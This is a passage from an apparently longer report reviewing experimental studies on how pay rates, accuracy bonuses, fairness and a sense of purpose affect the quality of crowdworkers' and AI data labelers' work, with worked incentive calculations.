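Good performance might produce interest instead of the other way around. An employee who is good with customers gets thanked more often and may come to enjoy the job. Managers may also give higher ratings to cheerful employees whose work is no better than anyone else's. Or something else could affect both interest and performance. For example, a bad manager who hands out the worst shifts could make people lose interest, work less carefully and stay only for the paycheck.

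Following people over time helps with some of these problems. In a cross-lagged study, researchers use people's earlier answers to predict their later ones, roughly as follows:

outcome at time 2 = a × (outcome at time 1) + b × (motivation at time 1) + other influences

If b isn't zero, motivation predicts how the outcome changes, even among people who started at the same level. This makes it less likely that burnout came first and changed their motives. But it doesn't rule out the bad manager as an explanation, because the manager is still there at time 2 and still wearing people down. The outcomes reported for the finance employees also don't include the quality of their work.

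The most serious problem is that Kuvaas and colleagues measured extrinsic motivation, which is different from payment. Two gas station attendants on the same wage can differ greatly in how much they think about the money. If the one who thinks about it more gets a lower rating, this doesn't show that either would do better work for less pay, and both might do worse.

Corduneanu (2020), in *Financial rewards and intrinsic motivation*, surveyed more than 800 people in various British industries. Those whose pay depended on their performance felt less autonomous, less competent and less connected to the people around them, and reported less intrinsic motivation. The strength of the relationship depended on how interesting the job was and on the employee's personality. But employers may prefer to pay by results in jobs where people already have little freedom or interest, which would produce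 the same pattern even if the pay did no harm.

The evidence that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cited therefore supports a modest version of their idea, that people who enjoy their work tend to do it better. It doesn't show that paying labelers makes their labels worse. Even researchers from Kuvaas's school note that extrinsic motivation can be less harmful than no motivation, and a bored, unpaid labeler might have none.

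### Paying for quantity

Payment can also lower quality without making anyone less interested in the work. Most jobs have several parts, and some are usually easier to measure than others. If an employer pays only for the parts that are easy to measure, workers have a reason to neglect the rest. Economists call this the multitask problem and usually trace it to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

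A piece rate for labels is a simple case. Suppose a client pays 20 cents a label, and a labeler can make a careless judgment in one minute or a careful one in three. An hour of careless work produces 60 labels and earns $12. An hour of careful work produces 20 labels and earns $4. Now suppose the labeler also cares about quality, and that getting a label right is worth an extra v dollars to them. They will work carefully if

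20 × (0.20 + v) > 60 × 0.20

which means that v has to be more than 40 cents.

If the client doubles the rate to 40 cents, then by the same calculation a labeler will be careful only if v is more than 80 cents. A labeler who values a good label at 50 cents would have been careful at the old rate and will rush at the new one. They care as much as before, but each careful label now costs them twice as much in lost earnings. An hourly wage removes the temptation to rush because careful and careless hours pay the same, but it doesn't give labelers a financial reason to be careful.

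The example assumes that there is always another task waiting and that the client accepts careless labels. It also leaves out the possibility that careful work is more tiring. Still, it shows why we can't assume that labelers have lost interest whenever quality falls after a change in pay. Appealing to their sense of purpose won't help much if they already care but would earn too little if they spent three minutes on each label.

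### A test on Mechanical Turk

In *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (2019), Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues looked for the multitask problem among crowdworkers. They hired 2,700 Americans on Mechanical Turk for $2 each to spend ten minutes typing out fragments of an ancient Latin text. The fragments were about 50 characters long and appeared as images in an old typeface, so workers couldn't copy and paste them and had to look closely at some letters.

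The researchers randomly assigned workers to earn a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 cents for each fragment they submitted. The bonus did not depend on accuracy, so workers who could earn one had a reason to type faster even if they made more mistakes.

Workers without a bonus submitted 22.2 fragments on average. Those with a bonus submitted about 1.4 more, an increase of 6%, whether they earned 1 cent or 5. To measure quality, the researchers counted the smallest number of characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each fragment, and divided it by the fragment's length. The average error was 1.8%, or a little under one wrong character per fragment, and the bonuses had no detectable effect on it.

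Fest and colleagues also found that people who submitted more fragments made fewer errors. This doesn't show that any given person could speed up without making more mistakes, because skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than poor ones. The comparison between randomly assigned bonuses is much more convincing.

To test whether workers had been careful only because they feared having their work rejected, Fest and colleagues hired another 400 people and told them that nobody would check for typing errors before paying the bonuses and that everyone would get automatic approval. Quality still did not fall. They concluded that online workers seem to take some pride in doing a decent job, whatever the incentives.

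Another possible reason is that accuracy takes very little extra time in this task. If typing a fragment carefully takes only 10% longer than typing it carelessly, then by the calculation above, a worker paid 5 cents a fragment will be careful as long as they value accuracy at more than half a cent, as even people with very modest standards would. But this can't be the whole explanation, because workers could have gone much faster still by typing nonsense, and few can have done so if the average error was under 2%.

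The workers were also unusually reliable, because the researchers accepted only people with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They may have developed careful habits, or doubted a stranger's promise that mistakes would have no consequences. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether workers become less careful over weeks of the same work.

Fest and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea that a small payment is worse than none. Their 1-cent bonus was smaller than the one that lowered scores in Haifa, yet it increased output as much as a 5-cent bonus did. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation may account for this. Students who volunteer for an experiment may stop thinking of it as a favor when someone offers them 3 cents an answer, but people on Mechanical Turk are there to earn money a few cents at a time, so they don't think of the work as a favor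 to begin with.

Praise didn't work as Deci might have expected either. Before the task, some workers read a message that said the researchers were happy to have them and complimented their "impressive approval rate". These workers submitted 5% fewer fragments than workers who saw no message, and their work was no more accurate. Deci had praised people for puzzles they had just attempted, whereas this message came from strangers who had not yet seen them work. Fest and colleagues suggest workers may have found the praise insincere. A different message, which asked workers to aim for 25 fragments, had no overall effect, although it seemed to cancel out the benefit of the bonuses.

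### Where labeling is most exposed

Piece rates lower quality in some real jobs. Fest and colleagues describe a 2013 field study by Hong, Hossain and others that found strong support for the multitask theory among factory workers in China. Hong and colleagues thought their results differed from those of many other studies because the factory did not reward quality and could not observe it, so workers had no reputation to protect. In contrast, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argued in 2015 that workers who are unsure how closely an employer is watching may do better work for a piece rate than for a fixed wage.

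Labeling can resemble either case. A client can check the transcription of a Latin fragment in seconds because only one version is correct, but many preference labels have no agreed answer, and checking even a factual label may take as long as making it. Judging long answers carefully also takes much longer than guessing, so labelers are more tempted to rush than the typists were.

Many labelers also don't know how clients check their work, which may keep some of them careful, but experience can remove that uncertainty. The member of Turker Nation who rated items in front of the television had never had a task rejected, and so had good reason to believe that nobody could tell. A piece rate is most likely to make labels worse when labelers believe careless work will go unnoticed, the tasks take real effort to judge, and more tasks are always available.

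## Does paying more, or paying for accuracy, produce better labels?

In experiments with crowdworkers, a higher flat rate has mostly led people to do more work, and only sometimes better work. Bonuses for accuracy have improved quality more, but only when they were large enough to notice and people could do better by trying harder. To pay these bonuses, a developer also has to be able to tell which labels are accurate, which is often difficult when labelers compare long answers from an AI model.

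### Why a higher rate may not buy more care

Suppose a client pays 10 cents an item, and a careful judgment takes 60 seconds while a careless one takes 10. A careful labeler finishes 60 items an hour and earns $6, while a careless labeler finishes 360 and earns $36. If the client doubles the rate, the careful labeler earns $12 an hour and the careless one earns $72. The careless labeler still earns six times as much, and the gap between them has grown from $30 an hour to $60.

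Clients who pay by the item often set the rate by timing a small pilot group, but workers' speeds vary so much that the rate can be far too high or too low. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) cites a case in which a rate set this way cost clients 168% more than one based on workers' actual average time, and another in which workers earned 16% less than the clients' intended hourly minimum. If the pilot workers are careful and later workers rush, the client will pay a generous hourly wage for rushed work.

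Suppose the client checks the work, accepting all careful items and rejecting careless ones with probability d. The careless labeler now earns $36 × (1 − d) an hour, so careful work earns more only if d is above 5/6, or about 83%. This threshold is the same whether the client pays 10 cents or 20, because doubling the rate doubles both careful and careless earnings.

That assumes there is always another item waiting. In many experiments, each worker can do the task only once, so a careless worker can't use the time they save to do more of it. If they could earn $6 an hour elsewhere, the 50 seconds they save on an item are worth about 8.3 cents. Being careful is worthwhile if

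payment per item × d > 8.3 cents

To make care worthwhile for workers, the client has to catch 83% of careless work at 10 cents an item, but only 42% at 20 cents. A higher rate can therefore encourage care when the amount of work is limited and workers think the client might reject careless work.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, then researchers at Yahoo, published an early test of higher pay in 2009. They paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order, which Watts called "actually quite difficult" when traffic was slow, according to The Penn Gazette. People who earned more per task completed more tasks but were no more accurate.

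Mason and Watts also asked workers afterward what a fair payment would have been. Workers named more than they had received, and those who had been paid more named higher amounts. Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first number people see influences their later judgments. If workers judge fair pay by what they are offered, those who are paid more may feel no better rewarded than the others, and so have no more reason to take care.

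Accounts of the experiment differ on whether workers could earn a bonus for accuracy. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe a fixed payment for each task. They find it unsurprising that quality didn't improve, since workers were better off doing acceptable work and moving on to the next task. But The Penn Gazette's report of a talk by Watts mentions a bonus for accuracy on top of the basic pay. If workers could earn one, the result would be more surprising, and it would be evidence against paying for accuracy as well as against paying more.

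Mason and Watts also found that a quota, which pays only when a worker completes a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. A developer could try something similar by paying for finished batches of labels, but the quota would have to include some measure of quality, because someone can fill a batch of fifty comparisons without reading any of them.

### Raising and cutting a bonus

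Yin and colleagues tested whether the size of an accuracy bonus matters. Each worker on Mechanical Turk did two tasks in a row, and each task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. In one experiment, the target was to click a green button more than 400 times in three minutes as it switched between two places on the screen. In the other, the target was to find all five differences between two pictures.

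When workers were offered the same bonus for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect, and people offered 32 cents did no better than people offered 4. Performance did change when the bonus rose from 4 cents or fell to 4 cents between the tasks. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved their click counts by 49 more than workers who stayed at 4 cents, and improved the number of differences they found between pictures by 0.3 more.

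Cutting the bonus had the opposite effect. When workers' bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4, their performance fell relative to that of workers who had been offered 4 cents all along, by 36 clicks in one experiment and 0.6 differences in the other. The simplest explanation is that 4 cents seemed like a poor offer to people who had just been offered 32.

A developer who lowers rates partway through a project may therefore get worse work than one who paid the lower rate from the start. Whether a developer could benefit from starting low and raising the rate later is less clear, because Yin and colleagues studied a single change between two short tasks, and the effect of a raise may fade once people get used to it.

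The experiments may also overstate how sensitive workers are to changes in the bonus. Yin and colleagues dropped the participants, about a fifth of the total, who misremembered whether the second bonus was higher, lower or the same. People who don't notice a change presumably don't respond to it. In the clicking task, the average worker also fell well short of 400 clicks, so a larger bonus may have seemed out of reach rather than more tempting.

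Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that nobody in these experiments worked without a bonus. Even the smallest bonus was four times the basic payment, which might have been enough to get people's best effort. If so, larger bonuses could not have improved their work.

An earlier study by Shaw, Horton and Chen, from 2011, compared fourteen social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk and found little difference in quality between most of them. Four linked pay to performance, but according to Ho and colleagues the bonuses were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. The only one of the four that clearly helped was a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. On matters of taste, that penalty has the same drawback as the "majority rules" grading that members of Turker Nation were wary of.

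### Paying for accuracy

To find out when bonuses work, Ho and colleagues ran a series of randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, they asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling mistakes inserted. The base payment was 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, while others received the extra dollar however well they did.

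Workers who automatically got an extra dollar and workers offered a bonus for accuracy both found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who received only the 50 cents. But the accuracy bonus cost much less, because only about half of the workers offered it earned it. Their pay averaged 97 cents, compared with $1.50 for those who got the automatic dollar.

In a second proofreading experiment, a 5-cent bonus did not improve the work, but larger bonuses did, with smaller gains as they approached a dollar. Overall, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. This may reconcile the two earlier studies, since Shaw and colleagues offered too little to motivate anyone, and Yin and colleagues may have offered so much that an increase had no further effect.

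Ho and colleagues also varied the target workers had to meet to earn the $1 bonus. Workers who had to find 75% of the mistakes that others found did better than workers who were offered no bonus. A 25% target seemed to help about as much, although the evidence was weaker. A 100% target had no clear benefit, perhaps because some workers gave up.

The wording of the target mattered. In an article with 20 mistakes, finding 25% of them is roughly the same target as finding "at least 5 typos". But workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than workers who had to find five, and the five-typo group did slightly worse than workers without a bonus. Workers with the percentage target didn't know how many mistakes there were, so unlike the five-typo group, they couldn't tell when they had found enough and may have kept looking to be safe.

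In the researchers' next task, workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures and said whether the pictures in each pair were identical. Comparing pay rates fairly is difficult on an open platform, because workers will choose the better-paid version if they can see both. To avoid this, the researchers first paid people 5 cents to agree to hear about future tasks. They then randomly divided 800 of these people into four groups and showed each group only its own offer.

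On this task, workers offered $1.50 got more pairs right than workers offered 50 cents. Workers offered 50 cents plus a $1 bonus for getting at least 80% of the pairs right did better still, although they could earn no more than the workers guaranteed $1.50.

### When trying harder helps

Bonuses made little or no difference on two other tasks. Ho and colleagues asked 220 workers to transcribe two handwritten passages, and offered some of them $1 for getting 90% of the words right in one of the passages. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right on average, so they had little room to improve. On the harder passage, accuracy was 93.5% with the bonus and 92.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

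The other task was to transcribe ten five-second recordings of people with strong accents. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room to improve, but none of the three bonus schemes helped the 400 workers who took part. They were probably already transcribing all the words they could make out.

Ho and colleagues call a task "effort-responsive" if people can do it better by trying harder. They suggest that a client test for this before paying for accuracy:

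1. Give the task to a small number of workers for a fixed payment.
2. Record how long each worker takes and how good their work is.
3. Check whether the workers who take longer do better.

Proofreaders found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent, and people comparing pictures gave 0.17 more correct answers. Time spent was not significantly related to quality in either transcription task. Slower workers therefore did better in the same two tasks where bonuses helped.

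Four tasks aren't enough to prove a general rule, but earlier research found similar results. Ho and colleagues cite Camerer and Hogarth's (1999) review of 74 papers, in which pay for performance improved average results on tasks where more effort leads to better work, such as remembering items, solving problems and doing clerical work.

The pilot test can also be misleading, because time is a crude measure of effort. Workers may take longer because they are being careful or because they find the task difficult. If the careful workers do well and the struggling ones do badly, the two patterns could cancel out and hide the fact that effort helps on that task. A more reliable pilot would ask a randomly chosen group of workers to spend longer and see whether their answers improve.

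### Fear of rejection

It is puzzling that proofreaders found more mistakes when they automatically received an extra dollar, since they didn't have to find more to get it.

Workers may have worked harder out of gratitude, because they learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the task. An earlier study on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs, found that people who accepted a job at $3 an hour and then got a raise to $4 did better work than people who were offered $4 from the start. But in the picture task, workers did about equally well whether the extra dollar was a surprise or part of the original offer, so surprise can't be the main explanation. Gratitude could still play a part, since $1.50 may seem generous even to someone who knew about it in advance.

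Ho and colleagues prefer another explanation, that workers worry about rejection. Mechanical Turk workers don't usually know how good their work must be for the client to accept it, so they see ordinary pay as partly performance-based, even if the client intends to pay everyone. They would therefore have reason to take more care when a rejection would lose them more money.

To test this in the first proofreading experiment, the researchers told half of the workers that they would get the basic payment if they found at least one mistake, and put the first mistake within the opening lines. Workers given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when everyone got the extra dollar automatically. The guarantee had no significant effect on workers who were trying to earn the accuracy bonus, perhaps because the bonus gave them another reason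 to be careful.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Fest and colleagues, in which workers who transcribed Latin didn't become less accurate when the researchers promised to approve all their work. One explanation is that proofreaders can save a lot of time by skimming, whereas typing carelessly may have saved the transcribers very little.

The promises also differed. Fest and colleagues told workers that nobody would check for errors, whereas Ho and colleagues told them that finding one mistake was enough. Workers may have taken the second promise to mean that the client expected little. The five-typo target may have had the same effect, which suggests that a client should be wary of announcing a low minimum standard.

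### Fair pay and staying on

Another theory is that people work harder when they think the pay is fair. Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work?*, paid 152 American crowdworkers either 40 cents or $1 for about eight minutes' work. They chose one amount below and one above the equivalent of $6 an hour, which Mechanical Turk workers typically considered fair at the time. Everyone clicked a target button as many times as possible in two minutes. They were also given instructions containing a hidden request to ignore the question at the end and click on the title instead, so anyone who answered the question had probably not read the instructions properly.

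Higher pay had no significant effect on either task, but it did lead people to rate their pay as fairer, with averages of 3.6 out of 5 in the $1 group and 2.9 in the 40-cent group. People who thought the pay was fair also clicked more. Ye and colleagues concluded that higher pay can improve performance by seeming fairer.

Their numbers don't give a client much reason to pay more on these grounds. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, the higher payment raised the fairness rating by 0.75 points, and each point went with 5.6 more clicks. That is a gain of about 4.2 clicks, or 3% of the average of 147. But among people who gave the same fairness rating, the better-paid ones made 7.8 fewer clicks. The overall result of paying more was therefore

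4.2 − 7.8 = −3.6 clicks

Neither the 7.8 nor the 3.6 was statistically significant, so higher pay may have made no difference at all.

Ye and colleagues also asked about fairness only after people had finished, and someone who had just done badly might well disagree with a statement like "My payment is justified given my performance". People who are generally cheerful about work might also click faster and complain less about pay. The researchers recruited for only one pay level at a time, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

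The hidden request is more relevant to labeling than the clicking task, because labelers often have to read carefully before they judge. About 82% of participants followed it, and neither pay nor perceived fairness had a detectable effect on whether they did. However, each person provided only one yes-or-no result, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect of pay.

Higher pay may do more to retain workers than to improve their work. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, hired 359 American workers to complete a half-hour questionnaire of personality and reasoning tests, and invited them to repeat it several weeks later. They paid 50 cents, $1 or $2 the first time, and the same amount, twice as much or four times as much the second time.

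Neither the starting rate, the size of the raise nor the total payment had much influence on how well people did. But pay strongly affected who came back. These are the percentages who returned, with about 40 people in each group:

| First payment | Same payment again | Double | Quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| $1 | 35% | 38% | 55% |
| $2 | 45% | 43% | 70% |

The raise itself doesn't seem to have brought workers back. Among those offered $2 the second time, 50% of the workers who had started at 50 cents returned, compared with 38% of those who had started at $1 and 45% of those who had started at $2. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that workers respond to changes in a bonus. But Auer and colleagues told workers about both payments at the start, so the second was not a surprise, and deciding to come back is different from deciding to try hard. They also posted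 the offers one after another over four months, so some of the variation may come from who was on the site at the time.

The worst-paid people in this study, who earned about $1.11 an hour, did not do noticeably worse than people who earned about $10. They may still have cared about the money, since people can work mainly for pay and do roughly the same quality of work at different rates. Auer and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig in which American crowdworkers rated money as their strongest reason for taking part in research. Ho and colleagues list the same study among those that found no improvement in performance from higher pay.

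### Why the results differ

Ho and colleagues explain their results by changing the usual economic model of a worker. In the simplest version, the payment is certain, so raising it can't affect effort. In theirs, the worker chooses a level of quality q to maximize

p × P(accepted | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the worker's cost of producing quality q. P(accepted | q) and P(bonus | q) are the worker's own estimates of the chance of getting each payment, and they may be wrong. The cost can be negative for someone who enjoys the task or takes pride in it.

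If a worker can do either careful or careless work, they will be careful when the extra cost is less than

p × (increase in the chance of acceptance) + b × (increase in the chance of a bonus)

This explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Most workers could read the handwriting accurately with very little effort, so they did so without a bonus. The accents were so difficult that no reasonable effort would have helped. The 5-cent bonus for proofreading was too small to make another reading worthwhile. The $1 bonus for reaching the five-typo target gave people little reason to be careful, because careless workers could expect to earn it too.

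A flat raise works only by making acceptance more valuable. It does nothing if workers believe the client will accept anything, or if their work is already good enough that they expect it to be accepted. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no benefit from higher pay because the tasks were easy or the instructions had already given workers an idea of what was acceptable.

The model doesn't explain why workers in Yin and colleagues' study behaved differently for the same 4-cent bonus depending on what they had been offered a few minutes earlier, although the effort of finding five differences and the reward for doing so had not changed. It would need another term for how the offer compares with what the worker has come to expect.

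### Judging long answers

Comparisons of two long AI answers are harder to score than these tasks, where researchers could check typos, clicks and transcribed words against a known answer. Whether effort helps depends on what the labeler is judging. If the answers describe how a law works, the labeler can look up the law, so more time should produce a better label. If they contain a medical argument that the labeler can't follow, more effort may not help much, as with transcribing an unfamiliar accent. For a choice between two poems, it isn't obvious what a better label would be.

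A developer could use Ho and colleagues' pilot test to find out, but it needs a measure of quality. If the only measure is agreement with the developer's researchers, the test will show whether extra time makes labelers agree with them. That is useful if the researchers' judgment is the standard, but less useful for finding out what most people prefer, since a labeler who thinks for longer may move toward the researchers' view or away from it.

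Paying for accuracy also gets expensive when careful people disagree. Suppose that checking two answers properly takes ten minutes and skimming them takes two. At $15 an hour, the eight minutes a labeler saves by skimming are worth $2. The developer offers a bonus when the label matches an expert's choice. If a careful labeler matches the expert 90% of the time and a careless one 50%, being careful raises the chance of a bonus by 40 percentage points, and the bonus must be more than

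$2 / 0.40 = $5

for each comparison. If experts themselves often disagree, a careful labeler might match one only 70% of the time. Care then adds just 20 points, and the bonus has to be more than $10. If care makes no difference to the chance of matching the expert, no bonus is large enough.

In this calculation, the goal is to match the expert, but labelers can also do that more often by learning what the expert tends to like. If the expert usually picks the longer answer, labelers can quickly earn bonuses by doing the same. The developer would see accuracy rise without getting more careful judgments.

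Bonuses can improve results on tasks that call for judgment. Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 workshop paper by Harris in which workers rated how relevant résumés were, and those who could earn a bonus did better and spent longer on the task. Rating résumés is closer to labeling than proofreading is. But before the researchers could pay for accuracy, somebody had to decide which ratings were right, and it is easier to do that for résumés than for a comparison of two long essays on an open question.

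The experiments are also less informative about flat pay for long projects than for short tasks. Ho and colleagues took steps to stop workers from choosing between pay rates, because they wanted to know how pay affects the same kind of person. A developer that raises its rates will attract different people, including some with more expertise and better-paid alternatives. Their design therefore excludes this benefit, which could be larger than any effect on effort.

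Labelers who work on a project for weeks can also learn things they couldn't learn in a ten-minute experiment, such as how the project's researchers want them to treat an answer that is helpful but partly wrong. If better pay keeps labelers from leaving, as it did in Auer and colleagues' study, it could improve the labels over several months even if nobody tries harder.

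## Do people who label out of interest or purpose do better work?

Labelers who care about the result have a reason to be careful even when nobody can check their work. In experiments, telling crowdworkers that their work has a good purpose led them to do more of it, but the gains in accuracy were smaller and less certain. Volunteers often do as well as paid workers or slightly better, but this probably depends as much on who volunteers as on the absence of pay.

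### Working for a good cause

*An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a good cause makes crowdworkers more accurate. The researchers gave Mechanical Turk workers a counting task based on malaria images. They told each worker that the client was either a charity or a company, and offered nothing, 3 cents or 10 cents, for a total of six conditions.

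Rogstadius and colleagues found that workers who thought they were helping a charity were more accurate. Higher pay led people to do more work but didn't make the work better. The researchers concluded that purpose and payment could reinforce each other, which is plausible, since someone can want both to help fight malaria and to be paid. If payment crowded out people's interest in a good cause, believing the work helped a charity should have stopped improving accuracy once money was involved.

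However, the experiment is weak evidence against crowding out. Only 158 of the 843 people who registered became active workers, about 26 per condition on average, and those who stayed may have differed between conditions. Someone who keeps counting for a charity probably cares more about malaria than someone who keeps counting for a company, so the charity's workers may have been more careful to begin with.

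Rogstadius and colleagues also never completed the unpaid conditions, which matter most for this question. The theory of crowding out is about the difference between rewarding people and not rewarding them, so comparing 3 cents with 10 cents can't show whether paying anything at all did harm.

### Tumor cells or "objects of interest"

For a much larger experiment, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to label medical images, each containing 90 cells. Workers had to click as close as possible to the center of every cell. The job looked like any other on the site, so the workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

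The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups. In an introductory video, they thanked the first group for helping and explained that scientists had more images than they could label and needed help finding tumor cells. They gave the second group no reason for the work and called the cells "objects of interest". They gave the third group no reason either, and warned them that their labels would not be recorded.

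Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second and so on, down to a minimum of 2 cents. They could stop after any image, so the number they completed shows the lowest pay they would accept for another one.

| What workers were told | Labeled at least one image | Labeled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping to find tumor cells | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
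| No reason | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Their labels would not be recorded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, people who thought they were looking for tumor cells were 23% more likely to label a fifth image than people who were given no reason for the work, even though it paid 6 cents and an image took about five minutes on average. But they were only 0.7 percentage points more accurate when the analysis treated each image separately and adjusted for the worker's country, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

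One possible reason is that there was little room to improve. By a looser standard, which accepted any click within five pixels of the center, workers already found about 91% of the cells. Another is that the satisfaction of helping may not depend on how well people help. Suppose a worker gets

p + m − c(e)

from each image, where p is the payment, m is the satisfaction of having helped and c(e) is the cost of effort e. A larger m makes another image worthwhile, but it gives the worker no reason to try harder on any of them. Someone who ranks chatbot answers for a cause they believe in might likewise do an extra batch without reading the answers more carefully.

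The purpose may also have had a benefit that doesn't show in the averages. Some people stayed because of it, and if they were less careful than the rest, they would have lowered their group's accuracy.

Quality did fall among workers who knew their labels would not be recorded. They completed about as many images as the group that was given no reason for the work, but the share of cells they marked accurately was 7.2 percentage points lower. The true effect may be larger, because more people in this group quit before labeling anything, and Chandler and Kapelner presume those people would have done especially poor work.

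It isn't clear that a lack of purpose caused this. Chandler and Kapelner point out that workers have no incentive to be precise if they know nobody will check. In a survey after the task, workers whose labels would be discarded rated its meaningfulness 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the group that had no reason for the work. So quality fell even though workers didn't rate the task as clearly less meaningful, but only those who finished could answer the survey.

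Fest and colleagues' Latin typists, by contrast, stayed accurate without any checks, but their client appeared to want the text. People may do decent work without supervision if they think someone will use it, and stop trying if they know it will be thrown away.

Among Americans, the tumor story raised ratings of meaning by 1.3 points but ratings of enjoyment by only 0.3. In the terms of Deci and Ryan's continuum, it increased people's identification with the goal more than their interest in clicking on cells.

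*Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance* reports a later experiment with a clearer effect on accuracy. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around rockfish, starfish and sponges in 150 underwater photographs. In one version of the task, Kaveti and Akbar explained that the labels would help protect marine life, and required workers to pass a practice test with worked examples. These workers made fewer errors and drew more accurate boxes. But the test taught people what the animals looked like and excluded anyone who failed, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the conservation message.

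### What volunteers want

These experiments gave a purpose to people who had come for the money. Volunteers have their own reasons for taking part. The website LabintheWild relies on one of them, curiosity about oneself. It doesn't pay people who complete its experiments, but shows them how they compare with everyone else.

*Personalized Feedback Versus Money* (Ye, Reinecke and Robert, 2017) compared almost 30,000 LabintheWild volunteers with 209 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Everyone saw 30 website screenshots for half a second each and rated their visual appeal on a nine-point scale, then rated them all again in a different order. Because there are no right answers about visual appeal, the researchers measured how much people's second ratings differed from their first.

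The volunteers' ratings changed by an average of 0.85 points. Ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, who earned 80 cents for the eight-minute task, changed theirs by 0.95. The 0.1-point difference was statistically significant but small.

The researchers paid another group of ordinary workers the 80 cents and also gave them the personal feedback that attracts people to LabintheWild. Their ratings changed by 1.01 points, so the feedback apparently didn't make people who had come for the money any more consistent.

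The most natural explanation is that volunteers select themselves. People who visit LabintheWild want to know how their taste compares with other people's, and they can find out only if they answer honestly. Most crowdworkers may not be interested in that comparison. If so, a developer can't get paid labelers to answer as carefully as volunteers just by offering them what the volunteers like, and would have to find people who already want it.

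The study doesn't show that payment made anyone less careful either, because Ye and colleagues never offered the volunteers money. They also tested "Master" workers, who had completed at least 1,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk with an approval rate above 98%. These workers changed their ratings by 0.86 points, almost the same as the volunteers, although they earned the same 80 cents as the other paid workers. Choosing paid workers by their record therefore improved consistency about as much as using volunteers.

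Consistency is an imperfect measure of care, though, because someone who gave every website a 5 both times would have a perfect score. If some paid workers did this, the average would make the paid group look more reliable than it was.

### Hunting for planets

Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), made a similar comparison on a task with right answers. Volunteers for the Planet Hunters project look at graphs of a star's brightness and mark the brief dips that occur when a planet passes in front of it. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers the equivalent of about $5 an hour to mark graphs that volunteers had already reviewed. Some of the graphs contained simulated planets, so the researchers knew where those dips were.

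Volunteers found 52% of the dips, and 66% of their marks were correct. Workers paid a fixed amount per minute found 50%, and 71% of their marks were correct. Workers paid per graph found 45%, and 66% of their marks were correct. Overall, the volunteers did about as well as the paid workers, and how people were paid seemed to matter as much as whether they were paid.

The volunteers' advantage was on the hardest graphs, where a larger share of their marks were correct than of the marks made by workers paid per graph or per mark. On the easiest graphs, the volunteers made more false marks than workers paid per graph or per minute. Some Planet Hunters members are very dedicated, including amateur astronomers who write their own software to analyze the data, and these members may have been better at recognizing faint dips. Many others visit once and never return.

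These results are less favorable to volunteers than those from Drafty, the spreadsheet of computer science professors. Drafty's visitors could choose what to edit, whereas the planet hunters and the crowdworkers judged the same graphs. The comparison between these two groups still isn't exact, because the planet hunters used a different interface and may have had to answer extra questions.

The paid workers also seemed to care about more than money. When Mao and colleagues asked why they had stopped, many said they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some were afraid it would be rejected, but others seemed worried about giving the client bad data.

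### Making the work more interesting

Developers can't always find volunteers, but they could try to make labeling less dull. Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024), in *Paintings, Not Noise*, tested one of the cheapest ways, changing the order of the questions. They analyzed results from 176 crowdworkers who judged whether each of 44 car advertisements conveyed joy, social status, human relationships, or freedom and mobility. Each worker received $9.15 for about an hour, including 25 minutes of labeling.

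One group answered all four questions about an advertisement before moving to the next advertisement. Another group checked every advertisement for one quality, such as joy, before starting again with the next quality. A third group answered the questions in random order.

People who worked through one quality at a time rated the task as more varied (0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1) than people who had the random order (0.36), even though the random order was mathematically the most varied. The first group also reported slightly more interest and less boredom, but these differences were too small to be conclusive.

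Accuracy was about 85% in all three groups. People given either of the structured orders worked faster, producing about 14 correct labels a minute compared with 12.5 in the third group. But this may have nothing to do with motivation, because answering four questions about one picture in a row takes less time than coming back to the picture four times.

Across all the workers, those who found the task more varied also felt freer and more interested, and the more interested workers were less bored. Knaeble and colleagues found no sign that this chain of feelings improved performance. They suggest that an hour may be too short for boredom to affect the work. They also hired only workers with good records and excluded those who failed attention checks, which removed many of the people whom boredom was most likely to make careless.

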